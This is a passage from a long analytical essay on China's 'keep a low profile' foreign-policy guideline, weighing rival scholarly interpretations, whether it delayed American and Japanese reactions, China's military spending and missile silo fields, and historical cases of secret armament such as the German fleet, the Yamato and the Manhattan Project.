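Jiang almost certainly gave the speech in 1998, though some sources date it to 1999. Xinhua's *President outlines foreign policy* (2004) describes the 2004 conference of envoys as the first since 1998, and The Japan Times' *Jiang pushed history in Japan ties* (2006) dates his address to 28 August 1998. The Japan Times article covers a different passage, in which Jiang told the diplomats to "continuously emphasize" Japan's wartime history and to keep discussing it forever. He evidently thought a low profile was compatible with a permanent quarrel with one of China's most important neighbours.

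Hu, who succeeded Jiang, used the phrase in 2003 and 2006 and added "actively" to it in 2009. Official news reports of the 2006 and 2009 speeches left the phrase out. Yamazaki writes that the public first learned of Hu's words from his selected works in 2016. But Yang had already quoted the 2009 version in October 2011 in *China Daily*, a state newspaper for foreign readers.

Xi's phrase dropped any mention of hiding and asked officials to seek achievements. By 2015 some observers thought it had replaced the old line. A Chinese commentary in 2017 described *taoguang yanghui* as something the country was leaving behind. A commentary has less authority than a leader's speech, but this one matched what Xi was saying by then. That year he began to speak of "great changes unseen in a century", which Chinese officials treated as an opportunity.

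In the mid-2000s Chinese officials also promoted the slogan "peaceful rise", devised by Zheng Bijian, a Party theorist who had written speeches for Deng and Jiang. They used it to reassure other countries that China's growing strength would threaten nobody, which meant acknowledging that strength openly instead of hiding it. The government later changed "rise" to "development", and Zhang suggests that the habit of keeping a low profile may have been the reason. In an essay reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, the senior official Dai Bingguo used the newer wording and denied that China had "any hidden agenda or ambition".

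### A strategy tied to American power

In *The long game*, Rush Doshi (2021) makes the strongest case that the phrase described a deliberate strategy. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden administration, built a database of Party documents, including memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials. He argues that the Party ranks its decisions as "lines", "guidelines" and "policies", in descending order of authority, and he treats *taoguang yanghui* as a guideline.

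In his account, the Tiananmen killings, the American victory over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union changed how Chinese leaders saw the United States. It went from being almost an ally against the Soviets to being China's main adversary. The leaders then decided to quietly weaken American power over China and avoid provoking a reaction.

Doshi finds that leaders explicitly tied the guideline to the "international balance of forces" and to "multipolarity", the idea that power was spreading to several countries. An account of his thesis in China Leadership Monitor calls such terms "polite euphemisms" for the balance between Chinese and American power. If he is right, the low profile was always conditional, and leaders would drop it as the gap narrowed. He thinks this began when the 2008 financial crisis persuaded them that the United States was weakening. Hu added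 "actively" to the guideline the following year.

The timing of Hu's change fits Doshi's account well, as does Deng's 1992 remark presenting quiet work as a way to become a great power. But little of what Doshi describes involves hiding capabilities. China delayed buying aircraft carriers, rather than buying them secretly, partly because they would have been vulnerable to American attack and partly because they would have unsettled its neighbours. It built mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. China also joined regional organisations, which Doshi thinks it did to slow them down and to reassure countries that might otherwise have joined an American coalition. Mastro (2022), reviewing the book, summarises the aim as weakening American influence without exposing China's own ambitions to dominate. If Doshi is right, China was hiding its intentions, as Liu Bei did, while its strength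 remained largely visible.

Other reviewers have questioned how well the evidence fits Doshi's account. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, suggests that China may have made some of its military purchases because it was short of money. If China went without an aircraft carrier in 1995 because it could not afford one, that does not show it was keeping a low profile. Paul (2021), in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, accepts most of Doshi's account up to 2016 but finds much less evidence for his claim that China now wants to displace the United States worldwide.

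Chinese leaders from Deng to Xi all warned that foreign powers wanted to stop China's rise, as another article in China Leadership Monitor acknowledges. If they voiced the same fear in every period, quotations about the American threat can't explain why the policy changed. Doshi needs evidence that their estimates of American strength changed, which is more specific and harder to find.

### A slogan against hardliners

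Yamazaki, building on work by the scholar Li Yanming, argues that the phrase was used mainly in a domestic argument over foreign policy. The Foreign Ministry wanted a moderate policy, but the military and much of the public favoured a tougher one. The two sides had already clashed in 1992 over how a law on territorial waters should treat the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They clashed again during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China made a show of being willing to use force. The ministry also had to make concessions in the talks on joining the World Trade Organization, which its critics could call weakness. Diplomats were harder to attack if they could say they were following Deng's instructions.

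His best evidence is a change in what Qian Qichen, the foreign minister, attributed to Deng. Qian's entry on diplomacy in a dictionary of Deng's ideas, published in December 1994, listed several of Deng's maxims, including "never take the lead", but not *taoguang yanghui*. A year later, at the ministry's symposium on Deng's diplomacy, he included it. Zheng Bijian used it at the same event, which Jiang attended. Zheng had also helped edit the volume of Deng's works that lacks the phrase, although the volume came out in China in October 1993, well after the remark of April 1992. However, according to a 2005 collection of his writings, Zheng was attributing the phrase to Deng as early as June 1991, so the change in the mid-1990s is clear only for Qian.

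After 1996 the phrase "keep a low profile" became common among diplomats. Yamazaki thinks its vagueness helped, because the foreign ministry could claim that almost any compromise was consistent with it. Pairing it with "accomplish something" protected the ministry from accusations of passivity. China's foreign policy became more cooperative from mid-1996, with more interest in regional organisations and friendlier relations with its neighbours.

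Yamazaki goes further and argues that the phrase was probably never official policy. Jiang did not mention it in his eulogy for Deng in 1997, nor did Hu in his speech on the centenary of Deng's birth in 2004. It does not appear in Party congress documents or in the Foreign Ministry's annual review of Chinese diplomacy. Leaders used it mainly when addressing ambassadors, who already agreed with it.

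He admits that his evidence is circumstantial, and some of it could support the opposite conclusion. The phrase was circulating in 1991, four years before the symposium, and the Party's propaganda department apparently included it in guidance to the press in early 1992. Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, says that Deng meant it for senior officials, and that few others knew of it at first because it was easy to misunderstand. Leaders might also prefer to leave a guideline about not attracting attention out of public documents.

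The 2006 conference is especially hard to reconcile with Yamazaki's argument that the phrase lacked official standing. Every member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, attended, and one purpose of the meeting was to agree on an overall foreign policy strategy. Hu used the phrase there. Yamazaki sees this as a show of support for the moderates, which it may have been, but it also gave the phrase the leadership's authority. He is more convincing about why the phrase became famous when it did. Doshi and Yamazaki could both be partly right, since officials can use a real guideline to win an argument with their colleagues.

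Yamazaki reads the phrase as an instruction to soldiers and nationalists to put up with compromise. On that reading, it was about avoiding quarrels and had little to do with whether foreigners knew how strong China was.

### Modesty, misread abroad

Yang Wenchang, a former vice foreign minister, wrote his article partly out of irritation that a senior American diplomat had asked him when China would show the United States the sword it was hiding under the table. Yang answers that the phrase about keeping a low profile is advice to plan calmly and carefully and work hard without display, in good times and bad, and has nothing to do with revenge or aggression. He says Deng was telling diplomats to watch events closely, seize opportunities and not "take the lead" or "carry the flag".

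If the phrase means modesty, China has no reason to abandon it after becoming strong. Yang expected the policy to last long because China still had a low income per person and many problems at home. Other officials also expected it to last. According to the diplomat Wu Jianmin, Premier Wen Jiabao told ambassadors in 2004 that the policy would not change even in a hundred years.

Yang's reading fits what Deng said in 1989 and 1990 better than the popular translation does, because those texts are about boasting and leadership. It fits Deng's 1992 remark less well, because he spoke then of working quietly for "some years" to gain influence, which implies that the need for quiet would pass. Yang also presents the literary history selectively. He mentions the sages but leaves out the tactical sense that Zhang considers normal, and the official who explained the policy with the story of Liu Bei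 was a Chinese diplomat. Finally, Yang was writing in English to reassure foreigners, and a government that was hiding its strength would have published the same article.

### The case for giving up the low profile

Some Chinese scholars thought the policy was out of date. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University argued that it had suited China's position in the early 1990s, but that China's standing had since changed fundamentally and hiding its capabilities would now only do harm. He wanted China to take up the more active diplomacy of a great power with responsibilities.

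Yan spoke of hiding capabilities, but he wanted China to do more and didn't suggest that it had secret strength to reveal. He argued that other countries will not treat a state as a leader if it refuses to act like one, however strong they know it to be.

Most of his colleagues were more cautious. At a national meeting in Lanzhou in 2010, Chinese international relations scholars concluded that keeping a low profile was still suitable and agreed on nine recommendations. China should not confront the United States, challenge the international system as a whole or lead an anti-Western bloc. It should learn to compromise, except on national unity, and use major international events to improve its image. Although the scholars were spelling out what a low profile required, none of the nine recommendations was to hide China's strength.

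### What leaders' words can prove

The speeches are better evidence of what leaders wanted their officials to hear than of what leaders believed, because the same leader may say different things to different audiences. At a Brookings discussion of Doshi's book, the China analyst Jude Blanchette pointed out that Xi does this, and that choosing which documents matter is subjective. The published speeches also leave out most of the discussion that produced them. No leader is on record ordering officials to conceal a particular weapon or publish false figures, but such an order would be unlikely to appear in a leader's selected works.

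Zhang summarises China's conduct after 1989 as four "nots": not confronting other countries, not making enemies, not carrying the flag of world socialism and not taking the lead. When the United States invaded Panama in December 1989, China condemned the invasion but did not organise mass demonstrations, as it had over Panama in the 1960s. In November 1990 it abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force against Iraq, although it had long said that countries should settle disputes peacefully. The abstention fits a policy of keeping a low profile, but there may be a simpler explanation. Zhang's translators mention a memoir by James Lilley, then the American ambassador in Beijing, which suggests that Washington had offered the Chinese foreign minister a meeting with President Bush in connection with the vote. The meeting took place on 30 November.

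The Taiwan Strait crisis is harder to reconcile with any version of the policy. China threatened force in 1995 and 1996, when it was supposedly keeping a low profile, so either the advice never applied to Taiwan or the military ignored it.

Zhang raises a more basic objection to reading the phrase as a plan to deceive. Liu Bei could not have told Cao Cao that he was pretending to be harmless without ending the pretence. A government that announces it is hiding its strength gives its rivals a reason to look harder. Whether the low profile delayed a foreign reaction is a separate question, but foreigners did know about the phrase. In 1996 the nationalist bestseller *China Can Say No* printed it on the back cover under Deng's name, and by July 2002 the US Department of Defense was citing it in a report on Chinese military power.

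## Did China's low profile delay a reaction?

By the early 1990s, Chinese officials had heard about the policy of keeping a low profile, and the United States did not formally name China as a major rival until December 2017. The policy may explain those 25 years, but China was also weak for much of that time, and other things could have kept foreign governments from reacting. Judging the policy requires comparing when China grew strong, when other governments knew it and when they acted.

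### Two timelines

In the table below, China's shares of world output are calculated at market exchange rates. The last two come from StatisticsTimes (2026) and the earlier ones from World Bank data. The military spending figures are adjusted for inflation and come from CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, which draws on SIPRI's database.

| When | Chinese strength | What other governments did |
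|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 4% of world output | Admitted China to the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| 2006–08 | $86 billion in military spending in 2006 | The US, Japan, India and Australia began the "Quad" talks in 2007 and dropped them in 2008 |
| 2011–12 | About 10% of world output; first aircraft carrier | President Obama announced a "pivot" to Asia |
| 2017 | About 15% of world output | The US National Security Strategy named China as a rival; the Quad resumed |
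| 2021 | 18.5% of world output, the peak; about 350 nuclear warheads; three new missile silo fields | The US and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines (AUKUS) |
| 2022 | More than 400 warheads | The US restricted exports of advanced chips in October; Japan adopted a military build-up in December |
| 2025–26 | 16.6% of world output; $335 billion in military spending; about 620 warheads; third aircraft carrier | Taiwan and Japan raised spending sharply; Washington softened its language |

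The United States was already watching China before 2011. It sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during the crisis of 1996, and since 2000 Congress has required the Pentagon to report every year on China's military. But it was late to make any serious attempt to slow China's growth or organise other countries against it.

Rivals also had less to react to at first. In 2000 China spent less on its military than Japan. CSIS calculates that by 2025 China was spending more than the next 22 countries in the Indo-Pacific combined. SIPRI (2026) finds that Chinese military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest run of any country in its database. A government that did nothing in 1995 may simply have judged correctly that China was not yet dangerous.

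### What China published, understated and hid

China did not hide its economic growth. It published its own statistics, its trading partners recorded what they bought from it, and foreign companies owned many of the factories. A country can't keep export-led growth secret, and this growth paid for everything else in the table.

China understates its military spending. Its announced budget for 2025 was about $246.5 billion, while SIPRI and another research institute, the IISS, estimate actual spending at about $336 billion and $341 billion. The budget leaves out some military research, parts of the space programme and the paramilitary police. In 2002 the Pentagon thought the true figure might be four times the official one, but by 2025 it estimated that actual spending was only 32 to 63 percent above the official figure. China may have become more honest, or the Pentagon's 2002 estimate may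 have been too high. Either way, Washington suspected China of understating its spending the most when it was least inclined to do anything about China.

Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, put China's 2024 defence spending at $471 billion, about twice the official budget of $232 billion. Less than half of the difference is spending that the budget omits. They estimate that China's budget leaves out about 30 percent of total spending, which would be roughly $100 billion at market exchange rates, and that the American defence budget leaves out a similar share. The rest of the difference arises because soldiers and many supplies cost less in China, so the same money buys more.

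Some estimates of China's military spending are higher. In 2023 Senator Dan Sullivan said it was probably close to $700 billion. Fravel and colleagues argue that such estimates overstate how much China's money buys at home. One influential study assumed that 1.2 yuan would buy as much military labour as a dollar buys in the United States. But a newly promoted American sergeant earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese one about 7,300 yuan, which implies 2.7 yuan to the dollar. World Bank surveys suggest that China's money buys less machinery and equipment than the exchange rate implies, because China imports much of the technology.

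As with the German air force after 1935, secrecy made some outsiders think China was stronger than it was. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that China has never disclosed how many warheads it has, and some American projections were too high. The Defense Intelligence Agency predicted in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s.

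China did keep some of its weapons secret. The naval analyst Andrew Erickson (2025), reviewing the Pentagon's latest report on China, lists capabilities he had not seen in any earlier publication, including a version of the DF-27 missile that can carry a conventional warhead 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. Such secrets could matter a great deal in a war. But other governments could judge China's rise without knowing about the DF-27, since they could see China's shipyards, parades and economy.

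### The missile silos

China's most ambitious unannounced construction project was three missile silo fields in its northern deserts. Work on the first, near Yumen in Gansu province, started in March 2020, and most of the construction came after February 2021. Decker Eveleth, a researcher about to begin graduate study, found the field in commercial satellite images, and the *Washington Post* reported the discovery on 30 June 2021.

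Lewis and Eveleth (2021) explain in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that researchers recognised the silos by the distinctive shelter Chinese builders put over each one during construction. Researchers had already seen such shelters at a missile training area near Jilantai, where parts of a silo lay visible outside. Yumen had about 120 shelters, spaced about three kilometres apart across 700 square miles of desert. Trenches, apparently for communication cables, joined groups of ten to what may have been launch control centres.

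A conventional high-resolution satellite image covers about 30 square miles, so an analyst would have had to know where to point the camera. The company Planet photographed the whole area almost daily with small satellites. Its images showed only objects about three metres across or larger, but that was enough to recognise a shelter.

Once researchers knew the pattern, they found the other fields quickly. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists searched the deserts of Xinjiang and announced a second field near Hami on 26 July, about four months after work there had begun. On 12 August a US Air Force research institute publicised a third, in Inner Mongolia. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that when journalists asked about Hami, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the situation. The three fields now have 320 silos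 in total.

The American government probably knew about the construction before the public did. *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China, and Many Questions*, the New York Times report on Hami, reported that American spy satellites had probably detected the work there months earlier. In May 2019, before the digging at Yumen began, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within ten years. Washington may therefore have learned little from Eveleth's discovery, which revealed the construction to the public.

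China may not even have expected to hide the silos, which are very easy to see from above. Lewis suspects that China planned to have more silos than missiles and move the missiles around, so that an attacker would have to destroy every silo. (Eveleth was neutral on this.) The United States considered such a scheme in the late 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. The plan works only if an enemy knows about the silos but not which ones hold missiles.

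That secret has lasted longer. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team regularly checks the fields and has not found enough evidence to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other sources. China came closest to acknowledging the silos at a parade in September 2025, where it displayed a vehicle labelled DF-31BJ. Korda thinks the J stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the army also uses to mean a silo.

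Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China now has about 620 warheads. They can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 only by assuming that as many as 160 warheads are meant for the new silos. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, but since 2022 it has not repeated its projection of 1,500 by 2035. The American stockpile is about 3,700 warheads.

In the inequality D + R ≥ T, the detection delay (D) was at most 15 months for the public and perhaps much less for Washington. The response delay (R) continues and shows no sign of ending. The head of US Strategic Command called the expansion a "strategic breakout", Republicans in Congress used it to argue for modernising American weapons faster, and the State Department invited Beijing to discuss how to avoid an arms race. None of this interrupted construction. By January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*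 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. A few more months of secrecy would have made little difference, because nobody was prepared to stop the project.

### Four explanations for the delay

If the low profile was holding back a reaction, alarm should have grown soon after China gave it up, and to some extent it did. Hu Jintao changed the wording in a 2009 speech, and Obama's pivot came two years later. But the strongest measures, from the 2017 strategy to the 2022 chip controls, came 8 to 13 years after the speech. Alarm had also risen once before, while the policy was in force. George W. Bush called China a "strategic competitor" during his 2000 campaign, and in April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, which led to an 11-day standoff over the American crew.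 That alarm had faded by the end of the year, although China had not lowered its profile any further.

The policy may still have helped by limiting what China did, as when it put off acquiring aircraft carriers. Once China had carriers, its officials and newspapers tried to reassure other countries by describing the ships as defensive and useful for rescue missions, but Mastro finds that this persuaded nobody. The Pentagon's 2020 report mentioned the carriers 19 times. Mastro also points out that Doshi does not assess whether the strategy he describes worked.

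Doshi describes a way China could have delayed a reaction without hiding anything. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* (2025), he argued that China sought WTO membership partly because membership would make it much harder for the United States to use trade as a weapon. On this account, Washington could see what was happening, but responding became harder every year.

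In *Getting China Wrong* (2022), Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist who worked for Vice President Dick Cheney, blames the delay on successive American governments' belief that trade would make China freer and give it a stake in the existing international order. He thinks they badly underestimated the Communist Party's determination to stay in power and its skill at taking the benefits of trade without loosening control. President Clinton argued in 2000 that by joining the WTO, China would import economic freedom, one of democracy's most cherished values. The 2017 strategy said that the assumption behind such policies had mostly proved false.

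The belief that trade would improve China fits the timing of WTO entry better than the low profile does. A government that holds this belief has no reason to fear Chinese growth and may want more of it. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston objects that the officials who designed engagement mostly had more modest aims than turning China into a democracy, so critics are judging them by a promise they did not make. If he is right, the belief explains less of the delay, because officials had other reasons to trade with China.

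Profit is one obvious explanation for a delayed reaction. American companies lobbied hard for normal trade relations with China in 2000, and many of them later depended on Chinese factories or customers. But profits were not enough to prevent the chip controls, which came in 2022, the same year that trade in goods between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion. By then some companies had also become less helpful to Beijing, after years of complaining about stolen technology and subsidized Chinese rivals. Trade probably did more to shape the reaction than to prevent it, since Washington restricted a narrow range of advanced technology and left most commerce alone.

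The attacks of 11 September 2001 explain why the alarm of that spring disappeared. The Bush administration wanted China's cooperation against terrorism and was soon fighting in Afghanistan and then Iraq. In November 2011, announcing the pivot, Obama told the Australian parliament that the United States was turning its attention to Asia after a decade of fighting two wars. The timing of both changes fits this explanation closely. However, Congress approved permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, before the attacks, so terrorism can't explain the most important decision of the period, or the six years between the pivot and the 2017 strategy.

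Japan also reacted late, although it was much less involved than the United States in the wars after 2001 and had its own dispute with China over the Senkaku Islands. American distraction is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the delay. Japan kept military spending at about 1 percent of GDP until 2023. By 2025 the share had reached 1.4 percent, which SIPRI says is the highest since 1958. Japan had long relied on American protection, and its voters were wary of rearmament. Its hesitation had little to do with ignorance, because its government complained about Chinese ships near the islands for a decade before it paid for a large build-up.

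David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) gives a more general reason for such delays. Leaders must choose between confronting a rising power now, while it is weaker, and waiting until they know more about what it wants. Confronting it now means losing money and trade to prevent a danger that may never arrive. Leaders who care mainly about the next few years will therefore cooperate, even if they can see how fast the other country is growing. Edelstein finds this pattern in earlier cases, including Britain's response to the rise of the United States in the late 19th century.

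Applied to China, his argument connects the other explanations. Trade offered near-term profits and terrorism was an immediate threat, whereas Chinese power was a problem for the 2020s. Engagement gave officials a reason to think that problem might solve itself. China's low profile added to the delay by keeping China from ever being the most urgent concern. The argument's weakness is that it is hard to measure how far ahead a government is looking, so analysts can easily infer a short horizon from the very delay it is supposed to explain.

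China's low profile probably delayed the reaction, but it was one of several causes and perhaps not the largest. It worked because China acted with restraint and was useful to other countries. Concealment contributed little, because Washington already knew the facts that would have justified acting earlier.

### Did capability or behaviour cause the alarm?

Many American commentators thought China became newly assertive around 2010. Johnston examined seven episodes behind this claim in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013). In some, Chinese policy had not changed; in others, it had become more moderate; and in others, China was reacting predictably to something new. He found clearly more assertive conduct only in maritime disputes. He thought the idea had spread partly because journalists and bloggers repeated it to each other.

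If Johnston is right, most of the alarm around 2010 was a reaction to China's growing power. Americans had once ignored China's protests, but similar protests worried them once China was the world's second-largest economy. A low profile would then have stopped working eventually, even if China had kept to it faithfully, because a country's ordinary conduct starts to look threatening once it is strong enough.

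Johnston wrote before China's behaviour changed more plainly. Starting in late 2013, China built more than 3,000 acres of artificial islands in the South China Sea and later put runways and missiles on some of them. In 2018 it removed the limit on presidential terms, which disappointed those who still hoped for political reform. Governments that became more hostile to China in these years could cite its actions as reasons.

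Alarm also seems to depend on more than capability. China's share of world output at market exchange rates has fallen since 2021, partly because of exchange rates, yet the chip controls and Japan's build-up came after the peak. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices, the World Bank's *ICP 2021* already put China's share at 18.9 percent and the United States' at 15.5 percent. But China's military power has kept growing throughout, so capability could still explain the alarm if governments were watching its missiles and ships rather than its economic output. The Pentagon reported in 2020 that China had the world's largest navy, with about 350 ships and submarines to America's 293.

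That reply is harder to defend for 2025. China was stronger than ever, but the preface to the Pentagon's annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), called it "logical" that China's military power would grow with its wealth and said US-China relations were stronger than they had been in many years. The previous year's report had called China a "pacing challenge", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*. The facts were no less alarming, since the new report also says that China's build-up has made the American homeland increasingly vulnerable. President Trump wanted better relations, and the two countries had agreed a trade truce that autumn after China threatened to cut off rare earth minerals.

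Actions changed less than words. In the same month, Washington approved a record $11 billion weapons package for Taiwan (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). China's neighbours did not relax either. Taiwan's military spending rose by 14 percent in 2025, its largest increase since at least 1988, which SIPRI links to rising tension and larger, more complex Chinese exercises around the island. Chinese flights into Taiwan's air defence zone had doubled in two years.

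Neighbours thus seem to respond to behaviour backed by capability. Small exercises by a weak China would have frightened Taiwan less, and a strong but restrained China would have given Japan's government a poorer argument for spending more. A country that wants to delay a reaction has to hide its strength if rivals respond mainly to capability, and China could not have hidden an economy of that size. If rivals respond mainly to behaviour, restraint will work without secrecy, but only while the country is content not to use its strength.

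China's leaders may have come to doubt that looking weak was safe. According to Semafor, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American pressure. If they believed this, China's leaders would have wanted the United States to notice the new missiles. They may still prefer to wait in other matters. Doshi said in late 2025 that China did not want to challenge the United States openly and hoped to use Trump's presidency to buy more time.

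## Other secret programmes and how long they stayed hidden

Germany's rearmament and China's rise went on for decades, so neither has a single date when the secret came out. The discovery of an individual warship or nuclear plant is easier to date. In the table below, "rivals" includes friendly governments that wanted to stop a project, such as the United States in the case of Israel's reactor. Many of the dates are approximate because governments seldom reveal when they learned a secret.

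| Project | What was hidden | From whom | When rivals first knew | When the public knew | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German battle fleet, 1898–1914 | Its aim, but not its size | Britain | 1898 | 1898 | Britain outbuilt it and settled disputes with France and Russia |
| Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers, 1930s | True weight: about 11,200 tons, declared as 8,500 | Britain, US | Suspected in the 1930s | After 1945 | Built large cruisers too |
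| *Bismarck*, 1936–41 | True weight: about 41,000 tons, declared as 35,000 | Britain | During the war | During and after the war | Nothing before the war |
| *Yamato*, 1937–41 | Weight of about 63,000 tons; 18-inch guns | US, Britain | Suspected by 1938; full details in 1945 | 1945 | Raised their own limit to 45,000 tons |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | The atomic bomb | Germany, Japan, Soviet Union, most of Congress | Soviet Union, by 1942 | August 1945 | Soviet Union spied on it and tested a copy in 1949 |
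| Israel's reactor at Dimona, from 1958 | Its purpose and a plutonium plant | US, Arab states | 1960 | December 1960 | US sent visitors, then accepted it |
| South Africa's bombs, 1970s–1989 | A handful of finished bombs | US, Soviet Union, others | Suspected in 1977 | March 1993 | Diplomatic pressure |
| Iraq's enrichment programme, 1982–91 | Plants and bomb research | Inspectors, US, Israel | Aim in the 1980s; scale in 1991 | 1991 | Dismantled it after the Gulf War |
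| Syria's reactor, about 2001–07 | The whole project | Everyone except North Korea | 2006–07 | 2007–08 | Israel bombed it |
| Iran's plant at Natanz, from about 2000 | The whole site | Inspectors, US, Israel | 2002 or earlier | August 2002 | Talks, sanctions and sabotage; bombing in 2025 |
| Iran's plant at Fordow, from about 2006 | The whole site | Inspectors, US, Israel | Before September 2009 | September 2009 | Sanctions and a 2015 deal; bombing in 2025 |

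### A fleet built under published laws

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took over the German navy office in 1897, wanted a battle fleet so strong that Britain would not risk fighting it. Building one would take about twenty years. For much of that time the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too weak to resist it, and Tirpitz called this period the "danger zone". German leaders feared a repeat of 1807, when the British bombarded Copenhagen and carried off the fleet of neutral Denmark. Their fear had some basis, because Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested doing the same to Germany, though King Edward VII thought the idea was mad.

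Tirpitz had as good a reason to hide his strength as anyone in this history, but he published his plans. The Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law doubled this to 38 in 1900. He needed the laws to commit the Reichstag to paying for the ships and replacing them as they aged. The fleet could also deter Britain only if Britain knew about it.

The German government played down the fact that the fleet was aimed at Britain. In a secret memorandum of 1897, Tirpitz named Britain as Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. Bernhard von Bülow, who directed foreign policy, tried to avoid quarrels with London while the fleet was growing. His policy was meant to reassure Britain rather than to conceal the fleet, and it failed. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, though it also had other reasons, and in 1914 it still had clearly more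 modern battleships than Germany.

In the inequality D + R ≥ T, the detection delay (D) was close to zero, and the response delay (R) was short because British yards could build at least as fast as German ones. Tirpitz would have had to hide the fleet for well over a decade to make up the difference, which was hardly possible with battleships.

Germany's building plan was public, but the pace of construction was less open. In 1908 Tirpitz promised two battleships to shipyards before the Reichstag had voted the money. The British government noticed signs of early work and feared that Germany was secretly running ahead of its timetable. In 1909, after a loud public campaign, it agreed to build eight large warships, although some ministers had thought four would be enough. This was the largest British response so far, and the secrecy over two ships had helped to provoke it. Germany did not build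 as quickly as the British had feared.

### Warships that weighed more than declared

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000. It was tempting to lie about a ship's weight because foreigners could see its length and guns but could not weigh it.

But they could judge whether the published figures were consistent. Japan announced that its *Mogami*-class cruisers would carry fifteen guns at high speed on 8,500 tons. The head of British warship design reportedly remarked that the Japanese were either lying or building their ships out of cardboard. Both were partly true. The first ships were heavier than declared, but their hulls were still too light for their guns. Firing trials and a typhoon damaged them in 1935, and strengthening them added more weight. Japan gained little from the false figure, because the fifteen guns it had announced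 worried the United States and Britain, which built heavily armed cruisers in reply.

Germany lied more successfully about the battleship *Bismarck*. British naval intelligence largely accepted the declared 35,000 tons, while Britain kept its own new battleships fairly close to the limit. But all Germany gained was extra weight on two battleships, *Bismarck* and its sister ship *Tirpitz*, which were about 17 percent over the limit. The British sank *Bismarck* on its first operation, in May 1941. The excess was easy to hide because it was too small to change the balance at sea.

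*Yamato* was far larger, at 80 percent over the old limit. It broke no treaty, because Japan had let its naval agreements expire before starting work in 1937. The navy hid part of the cost by asking parliament to pay for smaller ships that it never intended to build. It also screened the sister ship *Musashi* with so much rope matting that local fishermen ran short of rope. In early 1938 the American, British and French governments asked Japan whether it was building ships of more than 35,000 tons. When Japan refused to answer, they concluded that it was and raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. They still underestimated the ship, and the size of its guns remained secret until after the war.

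### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Germany and Japan never learned what it was doing. Only a few leaders of Congress knew, and Harry Truman did not get a full account until after he became president in April 1945.

The Soviet Union, America's ally at the time, had known about the work since at least 1942. Most of its information came from spies, but the scientific journals also offered a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

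Spies gave the Soviets about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The two most important spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both volunteered out of communist conviction. Hall, who was 19, told the Soviets that they needed to keep up with the bomb so that nobody could blackmail them at a peace conference. The Manhattan Project needed scarce talent in the middle of a world war, so it could not be choosy about whom it hired. Several agencies also shared the job of catching spies.

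The Soviets received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate spies, which persuaded them that it was not American disinformation. The leaders of the Soviet project needed this assurance because they had reason to think that Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed. The stolen design also weakened the effect of British and American efforts to buy up the world's best uranium ore, because it let the Soviets build a plutonium bomb, for which poorer ore was good enough.

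*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. The decision to publish an official technical history, the Smyth Report, within a week of Hiroshima fits this view, because General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that uncontrolled leaks would start a scientific battle that ended up in Congress. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist and a textbook.

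The Soviets would probably have built a bomb within a few years even without spies. They had no way of stopping the American one, however much they knew, so the United States did not owe its four-year monopoly to deceiving them. Secrecy may have mattered more against Germany, which might have put more effort into its own bomb if it had known how far the Americans had got.

### Israel, South Africa and Iraq

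Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958 with French help. American spy planes photographed the site early on, but analysts did not identify it until 1960. Israeli officials variously called it a textile plant and a metallurgical laboratory. After newspapers reported on the reactor that December, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was for peaceful purposes.

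American scientists then visited about once a year until 1969. Their Israeli hosts arranged the visits in advance and did not show them the plutonium plant, and the scientists reported no evidence of a weapons programme. President Kennedy pressed hard for better access in 1963, but in 1969 President Nixon privately agreed to stop pressing as long as Israel did not test or announce a bomb. By then Israel had probably had usable weapons for about two years. Washington was now helping to keep the secret, because an acknowledged bomb would have embarrassed both governments.

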